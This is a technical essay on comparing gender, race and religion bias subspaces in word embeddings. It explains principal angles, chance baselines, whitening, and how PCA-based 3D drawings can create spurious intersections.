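| span($e_3$, $e_4$) | 0, 0 | 90°, 90° | No, the planes are orthogonal |

Researchers often reduce the list to one number by summing the squared cosines. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides this sum by the dimension of the smaller subspace, so that 1 means full containment. In a toy example in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the sum equals the number of shared dimensions, but only because every cosine in that example is 0 or 1. In the table above, the pair of planes with cosines of 1 and 0 has the same sum as the pair with cosines of 0.707 and 0.707, but only the first pair shares a line.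 Showing that two bias subspaces intersect therefore requires the separate cosines.

Two different planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, which limits what three-dimensional plots of bias subspaces can show. In 300 dimensions, two planes usually share only the origin. Even if the gender and race subspaces shared a direction exactly, noise in the word lists would push the measured cosine below 1, so the most one could find is one cosine close to 1.

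### Subspaces have no sign

A principal angle between two subspaces never exceeds 90°, because a subspace that contains a vector $v$ also contains $-v$. This rules out Cheng, Ge and Liu's suggestion that successive removals might cancel out because the subspaces lie in opposite directions.

The angle between two signed directions can exceed 90°. Suppose the gender direction, from male to female, is (1, 0), and a race direction, from White to Black, is (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is −0.6 and the angle is 127°. If the race direction instead runs from Black to White, the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53°. The angle between the two lines is 53° in either case.

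The sign is useful for describing which stereotypes go together. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) represents a concept by the positive multiples of a vector, since the step from *king* to *queen* is the reverse of the step from *woman* to *man*. But the sign doesn't affect projection removal, because replacing $g$ with $-g$ in $(w\cdot g)g$ changes two signs, which cancel, and the same vector is subtracted. Opposite signs therefore cannot explain why one removal would undo another.

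### What chance gives

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. If one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/n$. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.06 for 300. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) shows that in high dimensions the angles follow a normal distribution around 90° with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$ radians. In 300 dimensions, 95% of random pairs are within about 6.5° of a right angle.

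For random subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$, the matrix $A^\top B$ has $pq$ entries, and the square of each one averages $1/n$. The squared singular values of a matrix have the same sum as its squared entries, so

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i\cos^2\theta_i\Bigr]=\frac{pq}{n}.$$

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves this for subspaces of equal dimension and confirms it by simulation. For two random planes, the expected sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles is 0.08 in 50 dimensions and 0.013 in 300.

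The largest cosine between two planes is usually bigger than the cosine between two lines, because it is measured between the closest pair of directions, one from each plane.

| | 50 dimensions | 300 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Two random lines: average size of the cosine | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Two random lines: cosine that 5% of pairs exceed | 0.28 (74°) | 0.11 (84°) |
| Two random planes: average largest cosine | 0.25 | 0.10 |
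| Two random planes: largest cosine that 5% of pairs exceed | 0.41 (66°) | 0.17 (80°) |

Suppose the smallest angle between a gender plane and a race plane is 70°. In a 50-dimensional embedding this would be unremarkable, since more than 5% of random pairs of planes are closer than that. In 300 dimensions it would be far smaller than expected by chance. An angle below 90° is not by itself evidence of a connection, because almost any two planes have a smallest angle below 90°.

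### Why real embeddings need a stricter baseline

This calculation treats all directions as equally likely. But word vectors spread out much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated word lists can give similar directions more often than it predicts.

*Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) measured the cosines between 2,000 randomly sampled vectors. The mean was 0.059 and the standard deviation 0.074 in a 300-dimensional word2vec embedding, compared with 0.192 and 0.211 in a 100-dimensional GloVe embedding. Random directions would have a mean cosine of 0 in both, with standard deviations of 0.058 and 0.1 respectively.

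Part of the excess comes from a component that all words share, the mean vector. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that subtracting it brings the average cosine close to 0 even if the vectors remain unevenly spread. Differences such as *she* minus *he* cancel the mean vector automatically, but they don't cancel the uneven spread. If $S$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair, the average squared cosine between two random differences is roughly

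$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}S)^2},$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With equal variances and no correlations this is $1/n$. Now let one of 300 uncorrelated coordinates have 30 times the variance of each of the others. It holds only 9% of the total variance, but the standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.058 to about 0.105, the value for a 90-dimensional space.

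*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, shows that beating the random-direction baseline can mean little. It compared four-dimensional subspaces for the same contrast in four domains, such as medicine and code. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, chance gives an average squared cosine of 0.00078. The persona subspaces scored 0.513, about 657 times as much, but those for writing style scored 0.801 and those for topic 0.455. All three scores were hundreds of times above chance, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing them with chance.

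For bias subspaces, a better baseline uses random word lists. To test a gender–race angle, one would replace the race words with random words of similar frequency, grouped into sets of the same sizes. One would then estimate a subspace by the same method, with the same number of components, and measure its angle with the gender subspace. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often unrelated words give an angle as small as the observed one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) compares subspaces from a language model with 1,000 random pairs, but it draws those subspaces at random instead of estimating them from random words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) is closer to the word-list baseline because it uses randomly sampled words as its baselines for cosines and for the variance explained by the first principal component.

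The lists need to be matched for word frequency because frequency affects cosines. In two regressions on embeddings from the language model BERT, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that doubling a word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011 in one and 0.02 in the other, other things being equal. If the trend continues over ten doublings, a word about a thousand times as frequent would have cosines 0.1 to 0.2 lower, which is more than the chance variation in 300 dimensions.

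Matching words by frequency does not give an adequate chance baseline when the race direction comes from first names, because an uneven mix of male and female names across the racial groups adds a gender component to that direction. Shuffling the names between the groups and recomputing the direction would show how much overlap with the gender direction arbitrary splits produce.

### Angles and correlations

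Even if the gender–race angle is smaller than these baselines, words with a strong gender bias may not tend to have a strong racial bias. That depends on how the words are spread along the two directions.

A word's score on a direction $a$ is its dot product with $a$. Across a set of words with covariance $S$, the scores on $a$ and $b$ have the correlation

$$\frac{a^\top S b}{\sqrt{(a^\top S a)(b^\top S b)}}.$$

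Take four words in two dimensions, with the orthogonal directions $a=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

| Word vector | Score on $a$ | Score on $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (2, −1) | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| (−2, 1) | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |

The covariance matrix $S$ is diag(4, 1), so $a^\top S b$ is 1.5, $a^\top S a$ and $b^\top S b$ are both 2.5, and the correlation is 0.6. The directions are at right angles, but words that score high on one tend to score high on the other, because both directions include the high-variance first coordinate.

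Scores can also be uncorrelated when the directions are not perpendicular. If $b$ is $(1,-4)/\sqrt{17}$ instead, the lines along $a$ and $b$ are 59° apart, and the scores have a correlation of 0.

The angle between two directions determines whether removing one changes the scores on the other. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal, removing $a$ leaves the scores on $b$ unchanged, however strongly the two sets of scores correlate. Whether gender and racial bias go together is measured by that correlation, and a small angle does not establish it. Cheng, Ge and Liu inferred that gender and race are "more correlated", which they could have tested by scoring a list of occupations on both directions. The result would also depend on the list, since occupations and the vocabulary as a whole can have different covariances.

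The cosine and the correlation agree if $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the word vectors vary equally in every direction. The cosines of the principal angles are then also the canonical correlations, the highest correlations one can get by choosing a score from each subspace.

### Training does not fix the angles

The angle itself depends partly on arbitrary features of the embedding. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple models that recommend items to users from the dot products between user vectors and item vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 leaves the dot products unchanged but changes the cosines between items. With one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions, and in an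 extreme case one of them gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common objective, which penalizes the two sets of vectors separately, permits only rotations, and these preserve cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that word2vec and GloVe fit dot products between word vectors and a separate set of context vectors. Any invertible matrix can be applied to the word vectors without changing these dot products, if its inverse is applied to the context vectors. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. Doubling the second coordinate of all word vectors changes the angle to 69°, and halving it changes the angle to 34°, but all three embeddings fit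 the text equally well.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the ambiguity disappears if the vectors have unit length and the training objective is compatible with this. That is a good argument about embeddings trained that way, but scaling word2vec or GloVe vectors to unit length after training doesn't help. Cosines don't depend on length, so scaling leaves the three angles in the example unchanged.

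The ambiguity is probably less severe in practice than in theory, because training is more likely to reach some of the equally good solutions than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* finds that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal in language models, although the training objective does not require it.

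*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that every invertible linear map preserves the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve the principal angles between them. If gender and race share a line exactly in one embedding, they also share one in any embedding obtained from it by an invertible linear map. An angle of 53° measured in the first embedding may change under the same map.

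The arbitrariness weakens the idea that the angle measures how related two stereotypes are, but not the idea that overlap causes interference. Projection removal uses the dot product of the embedding it is applied to, so the angles in that embedding are the right ones for predicting the effects of removal.

### Whitening

One way to remove the arbitrary stretching is whitening, a transformation that gives the words equal variance in every direction and removes the correlations between coordinates. With $\mu$ as the mean word vector, each vector $w$ becomes

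$$z=S^{-1/2}(w-\mu).$$

For the four words above, whitening halves the first coordinate and gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The cosine between two differences $d_1$ and $d_2$ after whitening is

$$\frac{d_1^\top S^{-1}d_2}{\sqrt{(d_1^\top S^{-1}d_1)(d_2^\top S^{-1}d_2)}}.$$

Stretching all the word vectors first changes $S$ to match, so this value stays the same. All the equivalent embeddings therefore share it, provided that $S$ comes from the same words.

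Whitening also changes the directions, which makes the result easy to misread. If $a$ and $b$ in the example are differences between words, whitening makes them proportional to (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and their cosine changes from 0 to −0.6. The new cosine equals the correlation between scores on the new directions, whereas scores on the original directions correlated at 0.6. Yao and colleagues make the general point that a difference between vectors and a direction for scoring them follow different rules when the coordinates change, although both are lists of numbers.

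Park and colleagues derived the same formula from a principle about meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Male/female and English/French are an example, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. A causal inner product replaces the dot product and makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. They assume that a random word's value on one concept is independent of its value on any concept causally separable from it. This assumption narrows the possible inner products but doesn't determine one, so they choose the simplest, $d_1^\top S^{-1}d_2$. In the language model LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concepts they tested were nearly orthogonal by this measure. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms.

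*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence because it appears in almost every case. Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Categories made of random words such as *toaster* and *penguin* gave similar results, and so did an untrained model's random vectors. High-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal by default, and whitening makes them more so.

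The causal inner product is a poor test of whether gender and racial bias are related. A true causal inner product makes causally separable categories orthogonal by definition, and gender and race are causally separable because people of any race can be of any gender. A right angle between them would therefore not be evidence about stereotypes.

Whitening can also change how much bias a test finds. When Ono and colleagues applied it to seven embeddings and ten WEAT tests, it changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of the 70 combinations. In the GloVe embedding, the effect size for European-American and African-American names with pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The effect size for male and female names with career and family words barely changed, from 1.72 to 1.63. Whitening improved the match between GloVe's cosines and human ratings of word similarity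 from 0.477 to 0.586 on one benchmark, but slightly worsened it for word2vec, from 0.686 to 0.661. The case for whitening before comparing bias directions is therefore reasonable for GloVe but weaker for word2vec.

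## What can a three-dimensional picture of the subspaces show?

The claim that bias subspaces intersect rests partly on a three-dimensional drawing by Cheng, Ge and Liu, who gave no values for the angles they compared. Cheng, Kim and Liu made similar drawings of gender and race and, in an appendix, of gender, race and religion together. They added the direction closest to all the planes and reported that the planes meet roughly along it.

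These drawings use PCA twice. The first PCA finds each category's directions, which are still vectors in the full embedding space. The second reduces each of those vectors to three coordinates, which can change the angles between subspaces. Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016) distinguish these two uses in *Geometry of Compositionality*. They apply PCA to the 10 to 20 words of a sentence to get about three vectors, each of which still has all 200 coordinates.

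### Why the planes have to intersect

For any two subspaces $U$ and $V$,

$$\dim(U\cap V)=\dim U+\dim V-\dim(U+V),$$

where $U+V$ contains every sum of a vector from $U$ and a vector from $V$. In a three-dimensional space, $U+V$ has at most three dimensions, so two planes share at least 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 dimension, which is a line. In 50 or 300 dimensions, $U+V$ can have four dimensions. For two unrelated planes it almost always does, and they share only the origin.

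The gender and race planes would intersect in the drawing however they are positioned in the embedding. A gender plane would also intersect a plane for an unrelated topic, such as kitchen utensils.

Three planes are a slightly better test, because each pair must share a line but the three lines can differ. If all three planes in the appendix drawing meet along one line, dimension counting alone does not explain it. But a rough match is easy to get, because for any three planes through the origin in three dimensions, some direction is within 35.3° of all of them. The worst case is three planes at right angles, like two walls and the floor at the corner of a room.

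### What centering does to two orthogonal planes

Suppose the gender subspace is the span of $e_1$ and $e_2$ and the race subspace is the span of $e_3$ and $e_4$, where the four are orthogonal unit vectors. The two planes share no line, and every gender vector is at right angles to every race vector.

PCA normally starts by centering, which means subtracting the mean of all the vectors. The mean here is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Subtracting it turns $e_1$ into (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), and the other three vectors change in the same way. The centered vectors sum to zero, so they span only three dimensions, and PCA can draw them without any further loss. With a convenient choice of axes, the coordinates are:

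| Vector | Category | Position in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Gender | (0.5, 0.71, 0) |
| $e_2$ | Gender | (0.5, −0.71, 0) |
| $e_3$ | Race | (−0.5, 0, 0.71) |
| $e_4$ | Race | (−0.5, 0, −0.71) |

The two planes now share the horizontal axis, with both gender vectors on its positive side and both race vectors on its negative side. Before the reduction to three axes, the centered gender vectors sum to (½, ½, −½, −½) and the centered race vectors sum to the opposite vector, (−½, −½, ½, ½). A reader would see two subspaces that intersect and point in opposite directions, although the original planes do neither.

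Four centered vectors always sum to zero, so the sum of the two gender vectors is the negative of the sum of the two race vectors. Unless both sums are zero, they lie on a line that belongs to both centered planes. Centering creates this shared line even in 300 dimensions, whether or not the planes were orthogonal before centering, so anyone who computed principal angles from the centered vectors would find an angle of 0° between any two categories.

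The position of the shared line is arbitrary too. PCA components have no fixed sign, so a program could return $-e_2$ instead of $e_2$ for the same gender plane. The centered gender vectors would then sum to (½, −½, −½, −½), and the planes would meet along a different line.

Cheng, Ge and Liu suggest that opposite directions make bias removals cancel out, but this fails because subspaces have no sign. Centering could explain why the subspaces looked opposed. With three categories, centering makes the three sums add to zero. If the original planes are all orthogonal, the centered sums are 120° apart before PCA reduces them to three dimensions.

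### If the plot was made without centering

Neither paper specifies whether the PCA for the drawing was centered, or whether all categories went through the same PCA. A paper's description of PCA can also differ from its code. The developers of Responsibly, a software library for measuring bias, note in a code comment that Bolukbasi and colleagues' paper describes PCA on the differences between ten gendered pairs, but that the paper's code subtracts each pair's mean from both of its word vectors. Centering before PCA would change the differences but not the vectors in the code, which already average to zero.

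Without centering, PCA keeps the three axes that preserve the largest share of the vectors' squared lengths. For two planes, let $u_1$ and $v_1$ be the unit vectors, one from each plane, that form the smaller principal angle, $\theta_1$, and let $u_2$ and $v_2$ be those that form the larger one, $\theta_2$. The squared lengths of these four vectors along the four axes add up to $1\pm\cos\theta_1$ and $1\pm\cos\theta_2$. The smallest total is $1-\cos\theta_1$, along $u_1-v_1$, so PCA drops that axis. This axis holds the entire difference between $u_1$ and $v_1$, so the drawing merges them into one line. The planes cross along that line at the angle $\theta_2$, which the drawing preserves.

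The drawing therefore always shows a smallest angle of 0°. Information about the real angle survives only in the share of squared length kept, which is $(3+\cos\theta_1)/4$:

| Smallest angle in the embedding | Smallest angle in the drawing | Squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 0° | 97% |
| 60° | 0° | 88% |
| 90° | 0° | 75% |

If a caption gave this percentage, readers could calculate the smallest angle. The percentage doesn't help when the vectors are centered, because four centered vectors always fit in three dimensions and PCA therefore keeps 100% of the variance.

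The line that Cheng, Kim and Liu draw for the closest direction adds little. They compute it as the first principal component of the categories' basis vectors. If they drew two planes using uncentered PCA on the same vectors, that component would also be the drawing's first axis and the line where the planes meet, so their line would automatically match the intersection.

Cheng, Ge and Liu write that they reduced "each bias subspace", which could mean a separate PCA for each category. Separate PCAs can't produce a meaningful picture with two vectors per category. Centering two vectors leaves them on a single line, so there would be no plane to draw. Without centering, each category would fill the first two axes of its own PCA, and plotting them together would put all the categories in the same plane. The angles in the plot would be meaningless because the axes would stand for different directions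 in each category.

### Can the drawing rank the angles?

The observation that gender is closer to race than to religion might seem safer, since a distorted picture could still get the order right. It need not. Add a religion plane spanned by $e_5$ and $e_6$, orthogonal to the other two. All three pairs of planes are now at right angles. Without centering, the six vectors have the same squared length along every axis in their six-dimensional space, so any three orthogonal axes keep exactly half of it, and PCA could return any of them. One possible choice is

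$$e_5,\qquad 0.5e_1+0.5e_3+0.71e_6,\qquad 0.71e_2+0.71e_4 .$$

With these axes, $e_1$ and $e_3$ both project to (0, 0.5, 0), and $e_2$ and $e_4$ both project to (0, 0, 0.71). The gender and race planes coincide, and the religion plane crosses them at a right angle. The picture has the same order as the published drawing, and all three planes share a line, although the subspaces do not overlap in the data. Swapping race and religion in the formula gives the opposite order and keeps just as much squared length.

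Real subspaces are never exactly orthogonal, so the PCA axes would not be entirely arbitrary. But if the overlaps are small, small differences between them determine the axes. Gender may well be closer to race than to religion in the Reddit embedding, but we can't establish that from the drawing.

### A similar drawing with numbers behind it

Mu, Bhat and Viswanath had already used this kind of drawing, and the same formula for the closest direction, to study words with several meanings in *Geometry of Polysemy* (2016). They represented each sentence containing a word as a subspace, and proposed that the subspaces for sentences using the word in the same sense intersect along a line. When they drew the planes for a few sentences containing *typhoon*, the planes met in roughly one direction.

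They also checked the claim in the full 300 dimensions. They represented each of 14,829 passages containing *typhoon* by a three-dimensional subspace and measured the cosine between the vector for *typhoon* and each subspace. The average was 0.693, compared with 0.305 for randomly sampled passages. This comparison supports their claim much better than the drawing does. The baseline should use real text, as it does here, because a random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a three-dimensional subspace, well below the 0.305 for random passages.

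Cheng, Kim and Liu also report measurements alongside their drawing. They used first names to build a reference subspace for combined groups such as African American women, and measured its cosine with the gender subspace, the race subspace, random vectors and their own closest direction. Their direction scored highest, but most of the cosines were close to 0, which they attribute partly to the small word lists. None of the cosines is between the gender and race subspaces, so they don't test whether those two intersect. The random baseline is also too easy to beat, because it averages the cosines of ten random vectors, and positive and negative values cancel.

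### What low-dimensional views do well

Two directions lie in a plane, so a flat picture can show the angle between them exactly. Three directions fit in three dimensions, so a plot with one arrow each for gender, race and religion could show all three angles correctly if its axes spanned the arrows and it kept the original origin. Subtracting the mean from three orthogonal arrows of equal length would flatten them into a plane, 120° apart.

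Rathore, Dev and colleagues (2021) built *VERB*, a visualization tool based on a similar principle. It represents each category by a single direction and shows a handful of words as points in two dimensions. The opening view comes from ordinary PCA, and they say it isn't especially meaningful in itself. The tool then rotates the view so that the bias direction runs along the horizontal axis, which makes a word's horizontal position its exact component along that direction. The vertical axis is the remaining direction along which the displayed words vary most. The origin stays in the center of the view because cosines are measured from it.

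In one example, the horizontal axis is gender, with *receptionist* and *nurse* towards the female end and *banker* and *engineer* towards the male end. Projection removal then moves all the points onto a single vertical line. The tool runs PCA again on the changed vectors to show users what structure is left. After hard debiasing, *receptionist* and *homemaker* are still close together, as are *lawyer* and *engineer*. Gonen and Goldberg measured this leftover clustering.

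VERB can also show that one category remains after another is removed. Rathore and colleagues removed a royalty direction, which they had built from *king* and *queen* on one side and *man* and *woman* on the other. In the new view, *man* and *king* were on one side and *woman* and *queen* on the other, so the gender difference remained.

In *Visual Exploration of Semantic Relationships in Neural Word Embeddings*, Liu, Bremer and colleagues name PCA and t-SNE as the usual ways to draw embeddings. t-SNE places similar words near each other but bends straight lines. Rathore and colleagues avoid it because a bias direction is a straight line and projection removal moves words along it. VERB's views still hide most of the embedding, so two words that appear close together may be far apart in the other 48 dimensions of its default embedding. The description of the interface does not mention any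 display of how much variance a view leaves out.

With more than three categories, a three-dimensional drawing may not have room for even one direction per category. Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) rejected dimensionality reduction for their tool, *WordBias*, because they thought it could inflate or deflate a word's bias scores and mislead users. The tool gives each category its own vertical axis, such as male to female or Christian to Muslim, and draws each word as a line that crosses every axis at the word's score. The score is the word's cosine distance to the average vector of one group minus its distance to the average of the other. The line for *nuns*, for example, crosses the axes on the female, Christian, White, old and poor sides.

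Users can select a range on several axes at once to list the words associated with a combined group. In the Google News embedding, the words for Black Muslim men included *gun*, *thugs* and *assassination*, and those for White Christian women included *romantic* and *virgin*. Such a plot can show whether words that score high on one category also score high on another, which bears more directly than the angles do on whether the stereotypes occur together. It can't show the angles between categories, because its axes are parallel by design.

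The plot introduces its own distortions. Each axis has only two ends, so *asian* appears to lean White on an axis that runs from Black to White. An option that ranks words by percentile can make a negligible score look large if most other scores are even smaller. One of the five experts Ghai and colleagues interviewed pointed out that categories such as race and economic status may be correlated. When two directions overlap, the same component of a word vector can contribute to both scores. For example, if the gender direction is (1, 0) and the race direction is (0.6, 0.8), the word vector (0.5, 0) has a component of 0.5 along gender and 0.3 along race, although it lies entirely along the gender direction.

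### What a plot of bias subspaces needs beside it

A drawing of planes should include their principal angles, computed in the full embedding before any centering of the basis vectors. *Reasoning about Linguistic Regularities in Word Embeddings using Matrix Manifolds* (2015) plots principal angles for pairs of subspaces built from family words. Such a chart takes no more space than a drawing of planes and works in any number of dimensions.

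If the planes are drawn anyway, the caption should state which vectors went into the PCA, whether they were centered, and whether all the categories share the same axes. It should also give the share of squared length that the projection keeps for each category, because a total can hide that one plane has nearly collapsed. A second panel could show planes from random word lists, drawn the same way. Those planes would intersect too, so readers could see how much of the pattern comes from the method.

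## How much do the directions overlap when they are measured?

No published study appears to report principal angles among gender, race and religion subspaces together with a chance baseline. Sociologists have measured the overlap between gender and social class directions, but to study the biases in text rather than remove them.

### Gender and class in old books

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built each direction by averaging the differences between pairs of opposites, such as *man* and *woman* for gender and *rich* and *poor* for class. They trained a separate embedding for each decade of the twentieth century on American books that Google had digitized. In the early decades the gender and class directions overlapped, with feminine words tending toward the upper-class end of the class direction. The overlap lasted until mid-century and had almost disappeared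 by the 1990s. The paper plots the cosines between the two directions but does not print their values.

They did report cosines for a wider search. For books published between 1890 and 1910, they took more than 400 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and computed a direction for each pair. They listed the five directions closest to gender and the five closest to class. The table shows some of these, with the angle each line makes with the gender or class line.

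| Directions compared | Books | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class and *weak*–*strong* | American | −0.292 | 73° |
| Class and *fortunate*–*unfortunate* | American | 0.291 | 73° |
| Class and *bare*–*covered* | British | −0.255 | 75° |
| Gender and *rugged*–*delicate* | American | 0.219 | 77° |
| Gender and *tender*–*tough* | British | −0.211 | 78° |
| Gender and *soft*–*hard* | American | −0.161 | 81° |

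Every value in the table is above 0.11, a cosine that only 5% of random pairs of directions exceed in 300 dimensions. That alone doesn't show they are significant, because the table lists only the largest of more than 400 values, and the largest of that many random values would also be high. There are 442 American pairs, and among that many random directions, the closest to gender would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 and the fifth closest about 0.15. The American class list, which runs from 0.292 down to 0.234, is well above those values, while the American gender list, from 0.219 to 0.161, is barely above them.

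When an embedding's variance is spread unevenly across dimensions, a measured cosine must be even larger to stand out from chance. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the leading principal component of the Google News embedding holds 3.65% of the variance, eleven times what it would hold if the variance were spread evenly. That alone raises the standard deviation of random cosines from 0.058 to at least 0.067. If the book embeddings are similar, the cosines on the gender list are about as large as chance would produce.

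Even so, the gender list is almost certainly not due to chance. Four of its five pairs are also among the five closest to gender in British books, and *rugged*, *loud*, *tough* and *bold* are all on the masculine side. Two lists of five pairs drawn at random from more than 400 would seldom share even one. So a cosine of about 0.2 can reflect a real association, but finding similar results in a second set of texts is better evidence for it than the size of the cosine.

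The printed cosines also look more precise than they are. The cosine between gender and *rugged*–*delicate* is 0.219, with a 90% interval of 0.213 to 0.224. That interval comes from training on 20 separate portions of the text, so it covers variation in the text but not in the word list. If a new word list rotated the gender direction as much as Dev and colleagues found it can, and the rotation was unrelated to ruggedness, the cosine would drop to about 0.17, well below the interval.

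Even directions for related ideas are far from parallel. The same sociologists later split class into several aspects and used longer word lists. Status was 79.3° from employment (owner versus worker), a cosine of 0.19. It was 85.5° from cultivation, a cosine of 0.08, which is within the range of chance. Employment and cultivation were 90° apart.

### Gender, race and religion

Kozlowski and colleagues also built a race direction, but they give no angle between it and gender. They checked all three directions against a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as *steak*, *opera* and *plumber*, on scales for gender, class and race. These are the correlations between the ratings and the items' scores in four embeddings:

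| Embedding | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Google's digitized books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

They did not trace race over the century, partly because the result for race in books was weak and partly because the words for racial groups kept changing.

Even in the news embedding, the race direction worked for first names but not for occupations. It always put two names in the right order when their survey ratings clearly differed by race. For occupations it did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the gender direction was right 92% of the time. Tests of bias often use occupations, so even a precise gender–race angle might reveal little about how stereotypes of jobs are related. The race direction is also based on few distinct words, since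 four of its six pairs are forms of *black* and *white*, which are also colors.

The claim that gender is closer to race than to religion comes from a smaller embedding, whose size Cheng, Ge and Liu list as 50. In 50 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random planes averages about 75°, with a standard deviation of about 5.5°. Even if neither race nor religion were related to gender, their angles with the gender plane would differ by about 6° on average. The gap would have to be about 15° to be distinguishable from chance.

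The second component of the gender plane may be mostly noise. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) reports that the gender subspace outside its dominant direction is not significantly different from a random one. If so, the second component can bring the gender plane closer to the race subspace by chance.

### What could make two directions overlap

Suppose a better study found a cosine of 0.2 between gender and race. That could have several causes, and they call for different tests.

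Unbalanced lists of first names can bring gender into the race direction. If a third of the average male–female difference gets in, and that difference is as long as the racial one and orthogonal to it, the cosine between the race and gender directions is

$$\frac{1/3}{\sqrt{1+1/9}}\approx 0.32 .$$

This cosine is larger than any in the table of antonyms, even though race and gender are unrelated in the example. To test whether an overlap comes from uneven lists, one can compute the racial difference separately for women's names and men's names and then average the two. If the overlap comes from uneven lists, it will disappear.

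Word frequency can do the same if the words for women and for Black people are both rarer than those for men and for White people. One can estimate a frequency direction from neutral words, subtract each bias direction's component along it, and measure the angle again. If the gender and race directions have cosines $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with the frequency direction and $c$ with each other, their new cosine is

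$$\frac{c-\alpha\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2)(1-\beta^2)}} .$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.4$, a cosine of 0.2 falls to 0.05. Matching the word lists for frequency is a useful second check, because frequency may have effects along more than one direction.

Short word lists add random error to the directions. On average, this error makes a real overlap look smaller, but in a single comparison it can also make unrelated directions appear to overlap. Splitting each list in half and comparing the directions computed from the two halves shows how large the error is. Suppose the cosine between the two halves is $\rho_g$ for gender and $\rho_r$ for race. If the errors are unrelated, dividing the cosine between a gender half and a race half by $\sqrt{\rho_g\rho_r}$ estimates the overlap without the error. For example, if $\rho_g$ is 0.8 and $\rho_r$ is 0.56, a measured cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.30. If the cosine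 between gender and race changes sign depending on which halves are compared, there is probably no stable overlap to correct.

The overlap may also reflect a real link between the two categories in the text. Kozlowski and colleagues' comparison across decades is good evidence of this for gender and class. They used the same word lists and method throughout, so neither explains why the overlap faded. The class direction also changed in a way that is consistent with a real link. Around 1900 it was close to *beautiful*–*ugly* and *graceful*–*awkward*, and by the end of the century it had moved towards *educated*–*uneducated* and *employed*–*unemployed*. Word frequencies could also have changed, so the frequency test would still be worth running.

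For gender and race, one could start with the survey, in which respondents rated the same 59 items on both scales. The ratings would show whether people consider the same items masculine and African American. If the two sets of ratings are unrelated but the embedding scores are correlated, the correlation probably comes from the embedding or the word lists. A stronger test would be to swap male and female words in half of the passages that mention race and retrain the embedding. The overlap should shrink if those passages cause it.

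### Generalized prejudice

Cheng, Ge and Liu offer another interpretation, that the biases occur together because people who are hostile towards one group tend to be hostile towards others. Psychologists have studied this pattern since at least 1950, first as ethnocentrism and later as generalized prejudice. In one analysis that Cheng, Ge and Liu cite, a single factor explained 50% to 60% of the variance in people's prejudice towards different groups.

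That finding is about differences among people. An embedding pools everyone's writing into one vector per word, so it contains no individuals to compare. One group of sexist writers and another of racist writers could produce much the same embedding as a single group of writers who are both.

Subtracting one group from another to get a direction removes most of what the groups share, including hostility that both receive. In the online comments that Cheng, Ge and Liu used for their toxicity classifiers, annotators had labelled 31.4% of comments about Black people and 28.1% of those about White people as toxic, compared with 11.4% of all comments. Comments about women were labelled toxic slightly less often than comments about men, at 13.7% and 15.0%.

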